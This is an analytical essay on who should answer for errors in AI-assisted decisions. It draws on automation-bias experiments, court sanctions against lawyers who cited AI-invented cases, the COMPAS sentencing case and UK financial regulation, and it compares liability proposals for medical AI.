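Blame for overruling a correct warning matters more because professionals often can't easily tell which warnings are correct. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

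When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. The suggestions were wrong unusually often for a medical product, so the figures don't show how often such errors happen in a clinic, but they show that experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong suggestions.

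The evidence as a whole is more mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Most of the nine used online workers or tested experts on unfamiliar tasks. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey also suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. The mammogram experiment is an exception, because its radiologists showed the bias while doing familiar work. But no patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they too had less reason to be careful than at work.

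Effort also affects whether people correct AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI's help. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra work, or when they had a favourable opinion of AI. Record-keeping rules that apply mainly to doctors who overrule AI add the same kind of extra work.

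Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before making up their own minds. The effect was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation written by a language model. This is a better argument than the one about jurors for reading scans before seeing the AI's flag, because it concerns whether the patient gets the right diagnosis.

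Wrong advice can also make people more confident. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people solving puzzles with a chatbot were right only about 31 percent of the time when it gave faulty advice, but having the chatbot made them surer of their answers. People who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it, even when they would be penalized for getting it wrong.

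### Does having to explain a decision help?

*Think Before You Accept* (2026) tested this on students who were revising their writing with AI's suggestions. Some had to write a justification each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion. They accepted fewer suggestions uncritically than the other students did, but they still accepted some that way, and many of their justifications were shallow. A radiologist who had to give a reason on every scan might likewise look a little harder at first but soon start entering a stock reason such as "agree with AI".

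Rewards for accuracy also affect how people use AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experiment with 180 participants, traces some overreliance on AI to badly designed incentives, not just to flaws in its users. A hospital that judges radiologists by how many scans they finish gives them a reason to accept an AI tool's answers, even if it also tells them to question those answers.

Hospitals can also vary who is held responsible for a diagnosis. Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomised experiment comparing ways of allocating responsibility when clinicians use AI. They concluded that a "dynamic" arrangement, rather than a fixed one, may let hospitals make fuller use of AI without making diagnoses worse. The participants diagnosed simulated cases online, so they did not risk being sued.

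In the classic experiment, published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked volunteers to carry out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Volunteers who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, overlooked fewer of the problems the aid missed and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Those who had to justify something else, such as their response times, did not improve in the same way. The effect of accountability therefore depends on what people have to answer for, so a hospital that questions radiologists only about delays shouldn't expect them to catch more of the software's mistakes.

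Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, because once they have committed themselves they tend to look for reasons why they were right. The audience for that explanation should have a legitimate reason to ask, know the subject well, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their decisions. It also helps if people don't know what the audience thinks, because otherwise they tend to move towards that view.

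The second danger complicates the case for double reading. A radiologist who writes "no bleed" before seeing the flag is less likely to be swayed by the tool, but may become attached to their first answer. The radiologist in the double-read version of the CT case looked again and still missed the bleed. Having a different radiologist do the second reading would avoid this but take more staff time.

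### Answering for the process or the outcome

Lerner and Tetlock's review distinguished process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they must answer for how it turned out. A radiologist who examined the flagged area, compared it with an earlier scan and mistook the bleed for a calcium deposit has a reasonable defense of the process but a bad one of the outcome.

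Outcome accountability judges experts on what patients care about, which is whether the diagnosis was right, and leaves them free to find the best method. But a single outcome is a poor guide to how well someone works, because a careful radiologist can miss a bleed and a careless one can be lucky. Fear of a bad outcome can also make people choose whatever is easiest to defend. Process accountability avoids these problems but can turn into box-ticking, as the students' shallow justifications suggest. Sluga's dissertation on judgement under accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, treats it as an open question which of the two produces more accurate decisions.

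In a negligence case, the court is supposed to judge the process, meaning whether the radiologist took reasonable care. But the case reaches court only after a bad outcome, and hindsight makes that outcome hard to ignore. The second CT experiment is encouraging because jurors gave weight to how the two radiologists had worked, even though both made the same mistake with the same result. Medical regulators can judge the process more directly, since they don't have to wait for an injury.

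### Careful checking or defensive agreement?

Doctors have noticed the pressure to agree with AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), all ten physicians interviewed worried that doctors might rely on AI uncritically, which could itself be negligent. One also worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they had accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, psychiatrists feared legal trouble if their own assessment differed from the software's, for example when a tool had flagged a patient as a suicide risk.

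*Explainability matters* (2025) argues that liability gives doctors a reason to always comply with an opaque system, regardless of its accuracy. The mock-jury results support only part of this. They suggest that radiologists have a strong reason to accept an alarm but much less reason to accept an all-clear, unless jurors learn that the tool's all-clears are rarely wrong. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore lead radiologists to report too many suspected bleeds rather than too few.

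Bernstein and his colleagues expect the same thing. They worry about defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves. In the CT case, a frightened radiologist would have reported a possible bleed, and the patient would have been better off. But if half of the tool's flags were wrong, as in one version of the first experiment, radiologists who accepted every flag would wrongly report a bleed in half of the flagged patients. Any of those patients who were having a stroke caused by a clot could miss a drug that might have helped them. They would be unlikely to sue, because few would learn that the flag was false.

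Liability might also stop doctors from consulting AI at all. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a mathematical model by Tinglong Dai and colleagues in which doctors use AI least when they are unsure what to do. This makes sense if doctors are thinking about a future trial, since consulting AI creates a record that could later contradict them. The effect applies only to tools that doctors can choose not to use, and the radiologist in the CT case may have had no choice.

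A more recent model, *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), suggests that raising doctors' liability can first reduce their use of an AI tool and then increase it. It considers a tool that is less accurate for one group of patients and a doctor who earns money by using it. When liability is low, the payment matters more, and the doctor uses the tool too much on that group. At a moderate level, fear of being sued makes the doctor use it too little. When liability is high enough, the developer has to make the tool equally accurate for everyone, so the doctor has less to fear and uses it too much again. The model shows only that these effects are possible, and it depends on developers responding to liability that falls on doctors.

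Fear of liability alone therefore seems more likely to make clinicians agree with alarms defensively and order extra tests than to make them check carefully. A radiologist can't control whether a jury will hear about an AI tool's false alarms, but can always avoid contradicting the tool. People are more likely to check carefully when they expect someone who understands the work to ask how they made the decision, even if nothing went wrong. This conclusion combines separate findings from jurors, students, flight simulations and mathematical models. None of these studies followed clinicians through a real change in their risk of being sued.

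An experiment now under way, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, will test part of it directly by separately varying how much people trust an AI tool and how accountable they are for its errors. It is due to finish in December 2027. However, its participants are forecasting product demand, and a bad sales forecast is much easier to correct than a missed bleed.

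## How do the forms combine outside medicine?

Few disputes about medical AI have reached a judgment, but other fields offer more evidence. Judges have punished many lawyers for citing cases that AI invented, and in 2016 an American court ruled on a prison sentence that drew on a computer's risk score. British financial regulators instead name the responsible person before anything goes wrong.

### One filing, three consequences

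English courts follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite past cases to support their arguments. A chatbot can invent a case with a plausible name and reference number.

Frederick Ayinde was homeless and had serious kidney disease, but Haringey council in London decided he was not a priority for housing. He slept on park benches, and in July 2024 he had a heart attack. The next month Haringey Law Centre, a charity, asked the High Court to make the council house him temporarily. Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, drafted his legal arguments. She cited five cases that did not exist, one of them supposedly from the Court of Appeal. She also wrote that the council had to house him while it reviewed its decision, although the statute only allows it to.

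In February 2025 the council's lawyer asked for copies of the five cases. A month later the law centre replied that these were "cosmetic errors" and that it owed the council no further explanation. Forey had drafted the reply, and Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, told a paralegal to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it.

In April 2025 Mr Justice Ritchie gave the first judgment, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each in wasted costs, which a court can award when a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct has cost somebody money. He also cut the legal costs that the council owed Ayinde's side from £13,500 to £6,500. The council had ignored so many court orders that he barred it from defending the claim, but he treated the lawyers' conduct separately.

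Ritchie could not tell whether Forey had used AI, but he didn't need to, because citing a fake case is improper wherever it came from. He thought one of the arguments she had supported with a fake case was good.

The second consequence was professional. Ritchie had the council send his judgments to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, and to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

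The third was a warning about contempt of court, which can lead to two years in prison. Two senior judges considered this in June 2025, in a second judgment also called *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). To be in contempt, the lawyer must have known that the material was false, or not honestly believed that it was true, so carelessness is not enough. Forey denied using AI for her research, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising. In the judges' view, she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and then lied about it in a witness statement, and both would be contempt.

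The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings. Forey was very junior, some facts were in dispute and her regulator was going to investigate. The court also couldn't examine the people who had trained and supervised her in proceedings against her alone. They warned other lawyers not to treat this decision as a precedent.

They then dealt with the problem of many hands better than most forums do. They referred Forey to her regulator again, asked it to look at her supervisors too, and referred Amadigwe to the SRA. They also cleared the paralegal, correcting an unfair impression left by the first hearing. Legal privilege had kept the law centre's internal messages from Ritchie, and from the documents he had seen, the paralegal appeared to have written the "cosmetic errors" email.

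The same judgment also covers an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank. The claimant had done his own legal research with AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the same judge the citations were submitted to. The High Court of Justice accepted that the solicitor had not known the cases were fake, which ruled out contempt, but still referred him to the SRA.

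The forums worked together because the misconduct happened in front of a judge, who could order costs, alert the regulators and raise the question of contempt. No forum in the CT case is in a comparable position.

### Harsher sanctions in 2026

In 2026 a tribunal in London ended the registration of Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered in England, partly over his use of AI. He was defending himself against the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) after a conviction for employing someone he knew had no right to work. His written defence cited authorities that AI had got wrong or invented. When the SRA's lawyer pointed this out, Kumar replied with an email, also drafted with AI, that contained more false material.

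The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off Abhishek Kumar. It said in *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026) that it had never before heard a case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. The Solicitors Regulation Authority did not allege dishonesty. ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* reports that the tribunal would have imposed the same sanction for either allegation alone, and that it gave great weight to his repeating the mistake. The tribunal did not count typing errors in references to real cases as misconduct.

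American courts have also punished lawyers more severely for how they responded to a mistake than for the mistake itself. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended two immigration lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, from practising before it for six months. It also fined them $2,500 each, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. Their firm prohibited AI, but unlicensed law graduates wrote the legal arguments, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. Sethi told the court that the fake cases were typing errors. At the hearing, Rounds denied several times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible.

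The Ninth Circuit held that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false document, however it was drafted, so the penalty was not for using AI. It also held that a prompt and honest explanation might have led to a lighter penalty. The lawyers' clients had already won their case, so the suspension did not depend on harm to them.

Sethi's suspension then led to another in the US immigration courts, whose rules presume that a lawyer suspended by a federal court should face matching discipline. Sethi denied knowingly misleading the Ninth Circuit, but in the Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney* (2026) he failed to rebut the presumption and received the same six-month suspension. An immigration lawyer may lose more work from this second suspension than from the first. In medicine, a criminal conviction has a comparable effect on a doctor's disciplinary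 case, but a finding of negligence does not.

Several other American courts went beyond fines:

- In Mississippi, a federal judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited inventions, and barred two of them from the district for two years, as Steptoe reports.
- In Ohio, the state supreme court suspended a lawyer indefinitely in November. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how she answered a request for four missing cases with 1,395 pages of other ones. The court was also punishing her for neglecting clients in matters that had nothing to do with AI.
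- In Georgia, a prosecutor's fake citations in a murder case found their way into a court order, according to Mealey's' *District Attorney, Assistant Sanctioned For Fake Citations In Georgia Murder Case* (2026). The state supreme court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

The Georgia case is the most worrying because the person with the most to lose was a defendant seeking a new trial. Judges and opponents do not always check citations. In *LNU v. Blanche*, the government's lawyers never pointed out the fake cases either.

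English courts have responded by changing the form for starting a judicial review, the kind of claim Ayinde brought. According to the Law Gazette, lawyers must now sign a statement on the form that the authorities they cite exist.

Invented cases are also the easiest AI errors to prove, since anybody can search for the case. The Ninth Circuit thinks AI may do more harm in the long run through a subtler error, citing a real case for a point the case does not support. Someone has to read the case closely to notice, and may then struggle to distinguish the error from poor legal reasoning. A misread scan is much more like this subtler error, so the courts' success against fake citations is little evidence of how well they would handle the CT case.

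### A risk score at sentencing

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and did not contest a charge over the car. Before sentencing, officials assessed him with COMPAS, commercial software that estimates a person's risk of reoffending by comparing their history and questionnaire answers with data on other offenders. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, plus two and a half for violating his parole, as ProPublica reports.

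Loomis argued that this was unfair because the company kept its formula secret, so he couldn't properly challenge the score, and because the formula considered his sex. An expert witness testified that COMPAS wasn't designed for deciding whether to imprison someone, and that judges knew very little about how it worked.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld Loomis's sentence. The justices thought he could check much of the information that went into his risk score, even if he couldn't see how the software weighed it, and that including gender made the predictions more accurate. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that the court also barred judges from using the score to determine how severe a sentence should be, and said they should explain that it is only one of many factors.

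*State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (Urban Milwaukee, 2016) reports that each score must also come with warnings for the judge. These state that the formula is secret, that studies have questioned whether the scores are fair to minority defendants, and whether anyone has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

These conditions are weaker than they look. The ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* explains that the justices found no violation because the judge had relied on independent factors. The judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the score, a claim that any judge can make and a defendant can hardly disprove. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far a judge should discount a particular score.

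Sentencing was hardly transparent before COMPAS either. A probation officer's impression of a defendant may be just as hard to examine, and nobody measures how often it is wrong. This is a good reason to allow risk scores, but not to let a company keep the formula secret from defendants whose sentences it could affect.

Loomis could not have sued the judge, because American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions, even malicious ones. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court protected a judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing. Immunity lets judges decide cases without fear of being sued. Bodies that discipline judges deal with misconduct and generally leave legal mistakes to the appeal courts, so Loomis had to appeal. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017.

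Suing the tool's maker is also difficult. In New Jersey, a mother sued the foundation behind a different risk tool after a man released with its help was accused of murdering her son. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product under the state's product liability law.

Political accountability comes from legislators, who can ban or require risk scores, and from voters, who elect judges in Wisconsin. A judge who releases someone with a high score may face terrible publicity if that person kills somebody, whereas nobody finds out if the judge imprisons someone who would never have reoffended. Elections therefore give judges a reason to follow high scores, much as the fear of a lawsuit gives radiologists a reason to accept an alarm.

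Risk scores are still common in American criminal justice. *State v. Loomis* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, described them as increasingly common in the reports that judges read before sentencing. Federal prisons now use one called PATTERN to help decide which prisoners can earn earlier release. Voters can limit the use of risk scores, as Californians did in 2020 when they rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. The EU's AI Act bans predicting crime from a person's profile or personality alone and classes many other tools for assessing the risk of reoffending as high-risk.

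### Naming the person in advance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to punish senior bankers, who could say that somebody else was in charge of what had failed. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016. Regulators must approve the people in a firm's most senior roles, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If a lending model goes wrong, the regulator can look up which senior manager's area it was in.

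Being named does not make a manager guilty. To punish one under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible for that part of the business at the time; and
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

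Because of the first condition, a manager cannot be held accountable under this duty if a lending model treats customers badly but breaks no rule.

No regulator appears to have brought a case about AI yet, but a case about older technology gives some idea of what reasonable steps might be. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard draws a similar lesson from past cases and thinks managers must consider carefully what a new AI tool is for. By the same reasoning, a manager who accepted a developer's accuracy figures without testing the model on the bank's own customers would struggle to show that they had taken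 reasonable steps.

The regulators do not plan special rules for AI. In 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said it would rely on its existing framework, and Addleshaw Goddard reports that the FCA has since promised examples of good and poor practice. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm caused by AI, according to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*.

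In January 2026 the committee concluded that firms had "little practical clarity" about how the rules apply to AI, as HFW reports. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about the AI they are responsible for (Regulation Tomorrow gives the full recommendation). FD Capital describes the hardest part of the question, which is what counts as reasonable when a model changes every week and contains parts the firm doesn't control. Approving such a model once would not be enough.

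HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that the FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the systems they answer for. Some in the industry object that managers shouldn't have to answer for systems they can't fully understand. The FCA is right if understanding a system means knowing what it is for, how it tends to fail and how to switch it off. Few bank executives could explain the mathematics of a lending model, and requiring them to would only encourage them to sign explanations that somebody else had written.

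Parliament is also considering a bill that would remove some of the regime's more detailed requirements from statute. In July 2026, Simmons & Simmons expected the bill to become law by the end of the year (*SMCR+ View*, 2026). In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the UK government promises firms more flexibility while "maintaining strong accountability standards".

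Naming a manager doesn't directly help customers. A borrower rejected by a faulty model can't use the duty of responsibility to sue the manager. They can complain to the firm and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but only if they suspect something went wrong.

### The four settings compared

The table scores each setting on five features that help the forms of accountability work together. The scores are rough judgements for an NHS hospital, a lawyer in England, a state court in Wisconsin and a British bank.

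| Feature | Medicine | Legal practice | Criminal sentencing | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed profession | Strong: the GMC can end a doctor's career | Strong: regulators and courts can both stop a lawyer practising | Weak: disciplinary bodies rarely examine a judge's legal mistakes | Partial: regulators approve senior managers, but not most staff |
| A victim who knows of the harm and can sue | Partial: patients know they are injured, but often not that AI was involved | Strong: the other side can look up the citations and claim its costs | Weak: defendants can appeal but can't sue the judge | Partial: customers can complain, but may not know that a model misjudged them |
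| An elected superior | Partial: a minister answers for public hospitals | Weak: no politician answers for a private lawyer | Partial: voters elect judges, and legislators can ban a tool | Weak: regulators are independent, though MPs question them |
| A person named in advance | Partial: a radiologist signs each report, but may have no say over the tool | Strong: a lawyer signs the document | Strong: the judge passes sentence in open court | Strong: a senior manager has a written area of responsibility |
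| Records that can be inspected | Partial: the hospital and developer hold the logs | Strong: anyone can search for a case | Partial: the defendant sees the score but not the formula | Partial: regulators can demand records, but customers see little |

Legal practice scores best mainly because the evidence is public and the other side has a reason to look for mistakes. Its scores would be lower for AI errors that don't appear in court filings. If a chatbot gives a solicitor bad advice about a will, the client's family may not discover the mistake for decades. Even in Ayinde's case, some of the evidence disappeared because a senior colleague advised Forey to delete her list of cases.

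A judge is as easy to identify as a bank's senior manager, but faces far less personal risk. A mistaken sentence normally leads, at worst, to a successful appeal, which may help the prisoner but only mildly embarrasses the judge. Naming a responsible person in advance achieves little unless a forum can also impose consequences. This is why sentencing depends so much on elected politicians for accountability, as the victims of automated welfare debts did.

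Finance has almost the opposite problem. The regulator knows whom to question and can fine them or ban them from the industry, but it usually has to find the fault itself, because each customer sees only the decision on their own application. A bank could turn down thousands of creditworthy people before anyone compared the results.

Medicine scores strongly only on licensing, which covers the radiologist but not everyone who chose the tool. NHS organisations in England must appoint a clinical safety officer for health software, but that officer has no personal statutory duty like a senior manager's. A hospital could name an executive responsible for each AI tool without waiting for a new law, though someone would still need to tell the family about the flag.

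## How should accountability be shared among clinicians, hospitals, developers and the state?

Naming an executive for each AI tool wouldn't decide who pays an injured patient or who has to fix the software. The main proposals assign those jobs differently. One way to compare them is by how well each would provide the explanation and compensation that the patient in the CT case needs, and make the hospital safer for the next patient.

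### Keep the clinician answerable

Patients and their families need to be able to find someone who can explain what happened. A family that has just learned that the software flagged a scan can ask for the radiologist by name, and the radiologist can explain their own reading of the scan. The family does not know who trained the software or chose its threshold. If several organisations share the duty to explain, each can send the family to the others.

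The public also seems to want a person involved. In 2026, the Health Foundation, a research charity, held workshops on medical AI with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. According to *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, the participants made human oversight one of their critical conditions for using the technology.

But the person who is easiest to find may have had little power to prevent the injury. This is true of a doctor who has to approve an opaque recommendation every minute, though not of the radiologist in the CT case.

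Supporters of this position can reply that explaining and paying are separate duties. The radiologist could have a duty to tell the family honestly how they read the scan, and to make sure someone from the hospital explains the rest, without being liable for a fault they couldn't have found. This gives the family what they most need from the radiologist. The claim is also much narrower than saying the clinician is responsible for whatever happens, and it leaves open who should pay.

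### Match responsibility to control

On 29 October 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, published a framework for clinical AI liability that gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, the AMA's principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm, not automatically on the doctor. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that much of how AI is built and deployed is outside doctors' control, so nobody should expect them to prevent every injury the software could cause.

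In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a similar argument about accidents in general. He argued that if the cost of an accident falls on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, that person has a reason to avoid the next one.

Who that is varies. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, discusses several documented failures of medical AI, and the party best placed to prevent the harm differs among them:

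- An American algorithm chose patients for extra care by predicting what they would cost. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. The developer had decided to predict costs, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could not have spotted the problem.
- The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool that warns of sepsis. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that it had missed 67 percent of cases at their hospital, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all inpatients. Other hospitals could have run the same check on their own records.
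- Clinics in Thailand used Google software to look for eye disease in people with diabetes. Nurses often had to take the photographs in poor light, and the software rejected about a fifth of the images. The clinics could have improved the lighting, but Google could also have tested the software in ordinary clinics first.

Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody is clearly assigned such tasks or nobody carries them out. Her framework would assign them at every stage of a tool's life and include ways to investigate incidents and compensate patients. She presents it as a proposal, not as a description of the law.

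Matching responsibility to control could leave the patient waiting while the other parties argue over blame, even though the principle seems fair. In the CT case, the developer would point out that its flag was correct. The hospital would blame the radiologist, who would blame the false alarms and the workload. All of them could be partly right, and the patient would need evidence from each to show how far each was responsible.

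A court can avoid much of this delay by making one liable party pay the patient in full, then letting it recover a share from the others. English law already allows this when several parties are liable for the same injury. The AMA's principle works best as a rule for dividing the damages among defendants, rather than as something the patient must work out before being paid.

### What the AMA wants to change in law

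In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for state and federal legislation, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The table shows what would change for American patients and doctors.

| Situation | Who bears the cost or burden now | Who would bear it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI product injures a patient although the doctor used it as intended | The doctor or their insurer if the doctor was negligent; otherwise often the patient | The manufacturer or vendor |
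| A hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, and it causes a harmful error | Mostly the same people | Whoever required it |
| An AI company is liable but can't afford to pay | The patient | The company's insurer, because the company would have to carry adequate cover |
| A product has weaknesses that doctors and hospitals don't know about | Doctors and hospitals, who have to discover them | The company, which would have to disclose limitations and performance data |
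| A doctor misuses a product | The doctor | Still the doctor |

Compulsory insurance would help patients only if the company were liable, which the developer in *Sampson v HeartWise* was not. If a state protected doctors without making developers liable, some patients would have nobody to sue. The AMA wants manufacturers and vendors to take over the responsibility, so legislators would need to protect doctors and make developers liable at the same time.

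Contracts could still undo the change through indemnification clauses, which are promises to cover another party's losses. If a hospital has promised to cover the developer's losses, it pays even when a court holds the developer liable. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the October framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

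The words "as intended" would also cause arguments. The radiologist in the CT case used the tool as intended, by considering its flag and making their own judgement. The proposed protection still shouldn't apply, because the tool's warning was correct and so the tool didn't injure the patient. But if the law were loosely worded, the radiologist's lawyers might be able to argue that it did apply.

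There is some tension in the AMA's position. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and remain under their oversight. If doctors insist on having the final say, it is fair to ask why they should not be liable when they get it wrong. The AMA's best answer is that a doctor can have the final say about a patient while having no say in how the software was built or whether the hospital bought it. That answer is convincing when the software's flaw was hidden, but not when the doctor missed something that a competent colleague would have caught.

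### Make the hospital answer for everything

A hospital chooses the tool, trains the staff, keeps the records and decides how long a radiologist has for each scan. It also has insurance or public money to pay compensation. In the 1990s the American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Paul Weiler proposed making hospitals, rather than individual doctors, liable for negligent treatment, an arrangement called enterprise liability. Applied to AI, it could make a hospital liable for any careless treatment or faulty software on its premises, whoever was at fault.

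NHS patients in England already have something close to this, through vicarious liability and hospitals' non-delegable duty. Under the full version, the patient would also not have to identify who was at fault. The patient in the CT case could show that somebody should have acted on a correct warning, and leave the hospital to work out who.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform, because many are "black boxes" whose flaws are hard to identify. A small hospital that had to pay for every error might stop using a good tool, or order radiologists to report a bleed whenever the software flagged one.

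A hospital can find out how often a tool is wrong on its own patients without understanding the code. It can refuse to buy without performance data and insist that the developer share the cost of claims. A large NHS trust may have enough bargaining power to get these terms, but a rural American hospital negotiating with a multinational company probably doesn't. National purchasing contracts with standard terms would help smaller hospitals and save each one from testing the same product from scratch.

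### Hold developers strictly liable

The best argument for strict liability, which the EU's new product rules impose on developers, is that the developer is best placed to notice a pattern of injuries. If a flaw injures one patient in each of 50 hospitals, every hospital may treat its case as bad luck, but the developer can see all 50 and correct the software everywhere. It can also spread the cost of claims across its customers by charging slightly more.

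This doesn't help the patient in the CT case, because the tool wasn't defective. Legislators could widen the rule to cover any injury in which AI played a part, but then the developer would have to pay when a radiologist ignored the tool's correct warning.

Strict liability could also lead developers to make the tool raise more false alarms because they, like radiologists, would have more to fear from a missed bleed than from a false alarm. The tool in the earlier example catches 45 of the 50 bleeds in 1,000 scans and raises 86 false alarms. If the developer lowered the threshold, the tool might catch 48 bleeds but raise 200 false alarms. Only about one flag in five would then be right, compared with one in three before, and radiologists would have more reason to ignore every flag.

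Regulators can set a maximum rate of false alarms, and courts could treat an excessive rate as a defect. The cost of insurance is harder to predict. Insurers can charge less for safer tools, which rewards careful developers, but they have very few claims to base prices on. A start-up might pay a high premium because nobody knows how risky its product is.

Device makers are also resisting some duties that would apply before anyone makes a legal claim. According to Bettelheim, their trade group AdvaMed wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That request is reasonable for a tool that edits appointment letters, but not for one that looks for brain bleeds.

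### Compensate patients from a public fund

New Zealand has separated compensation from blame since 1974. People injured by medical treatment apply to a public accident scheme, which can pay for care and replace up to 80 percent of lost earnings. They don't have to prove that anyone was negligent, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The law defines treatment to include diagnosis, the failure of a tool, and the policies and systems that directly support care. It would therefore make little difference to a patient whether the radiologist, the software or the hospital's procedure had failed.

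The best argument for such a fund is that lawsuits compensate so few injured patients. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2 percent of those injured by negligence made a malpractice claim. Claims involving AI could be even rarer, since they may require experts in both software and medicine.

A fund doesn't remove the need to prove what caused the injury. New Zealand's scheme excludes harm caused wholly or substantially by the patient's existing condition. If the patient in the CT case would probably have suffered the same brain damage without t-PA, their claim could fail there for much the same reason as in an English court, though they would get a decision sooner and without paying for a trial.

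Critics worry that hospitals and developers will become careless if injured people can't sue them, but the threat of a lawsuit is a weak incentive when an insurer or the state pays the damages. New Zealand also keeps other forms of accountability. An independent commissioner investigates patients' complaints, regulators can discipline professionals, and the accident scheme must report any risk of harm to the public that it finds when handling claims. A fund for AI injuries could also report such risks, and could charge developers more if their tools led to more claims.

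A fund that covered only injuries involving AI would be hard to justify. Two patients could suffer the same injury from the same kind of missed bleed, and one would get quick compensation because software had been running in the background. Lawyers would also argue over whether AI had caused each injury. New Zealand avoids both problems by covering all injuries from treatment, but that costs more, and a government is unlikely to set up such a large scheme for AI alone.

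A levy could pay for a narrower fund. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. But a levy on AI scans would have to cover the whole country to be useful. A hospital that paid £2 for each of 50,000 scans a year would contribute £100,000, while one patient with severe brain damage may need millions for lifelong care.

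### Testing the proposals on the CT case

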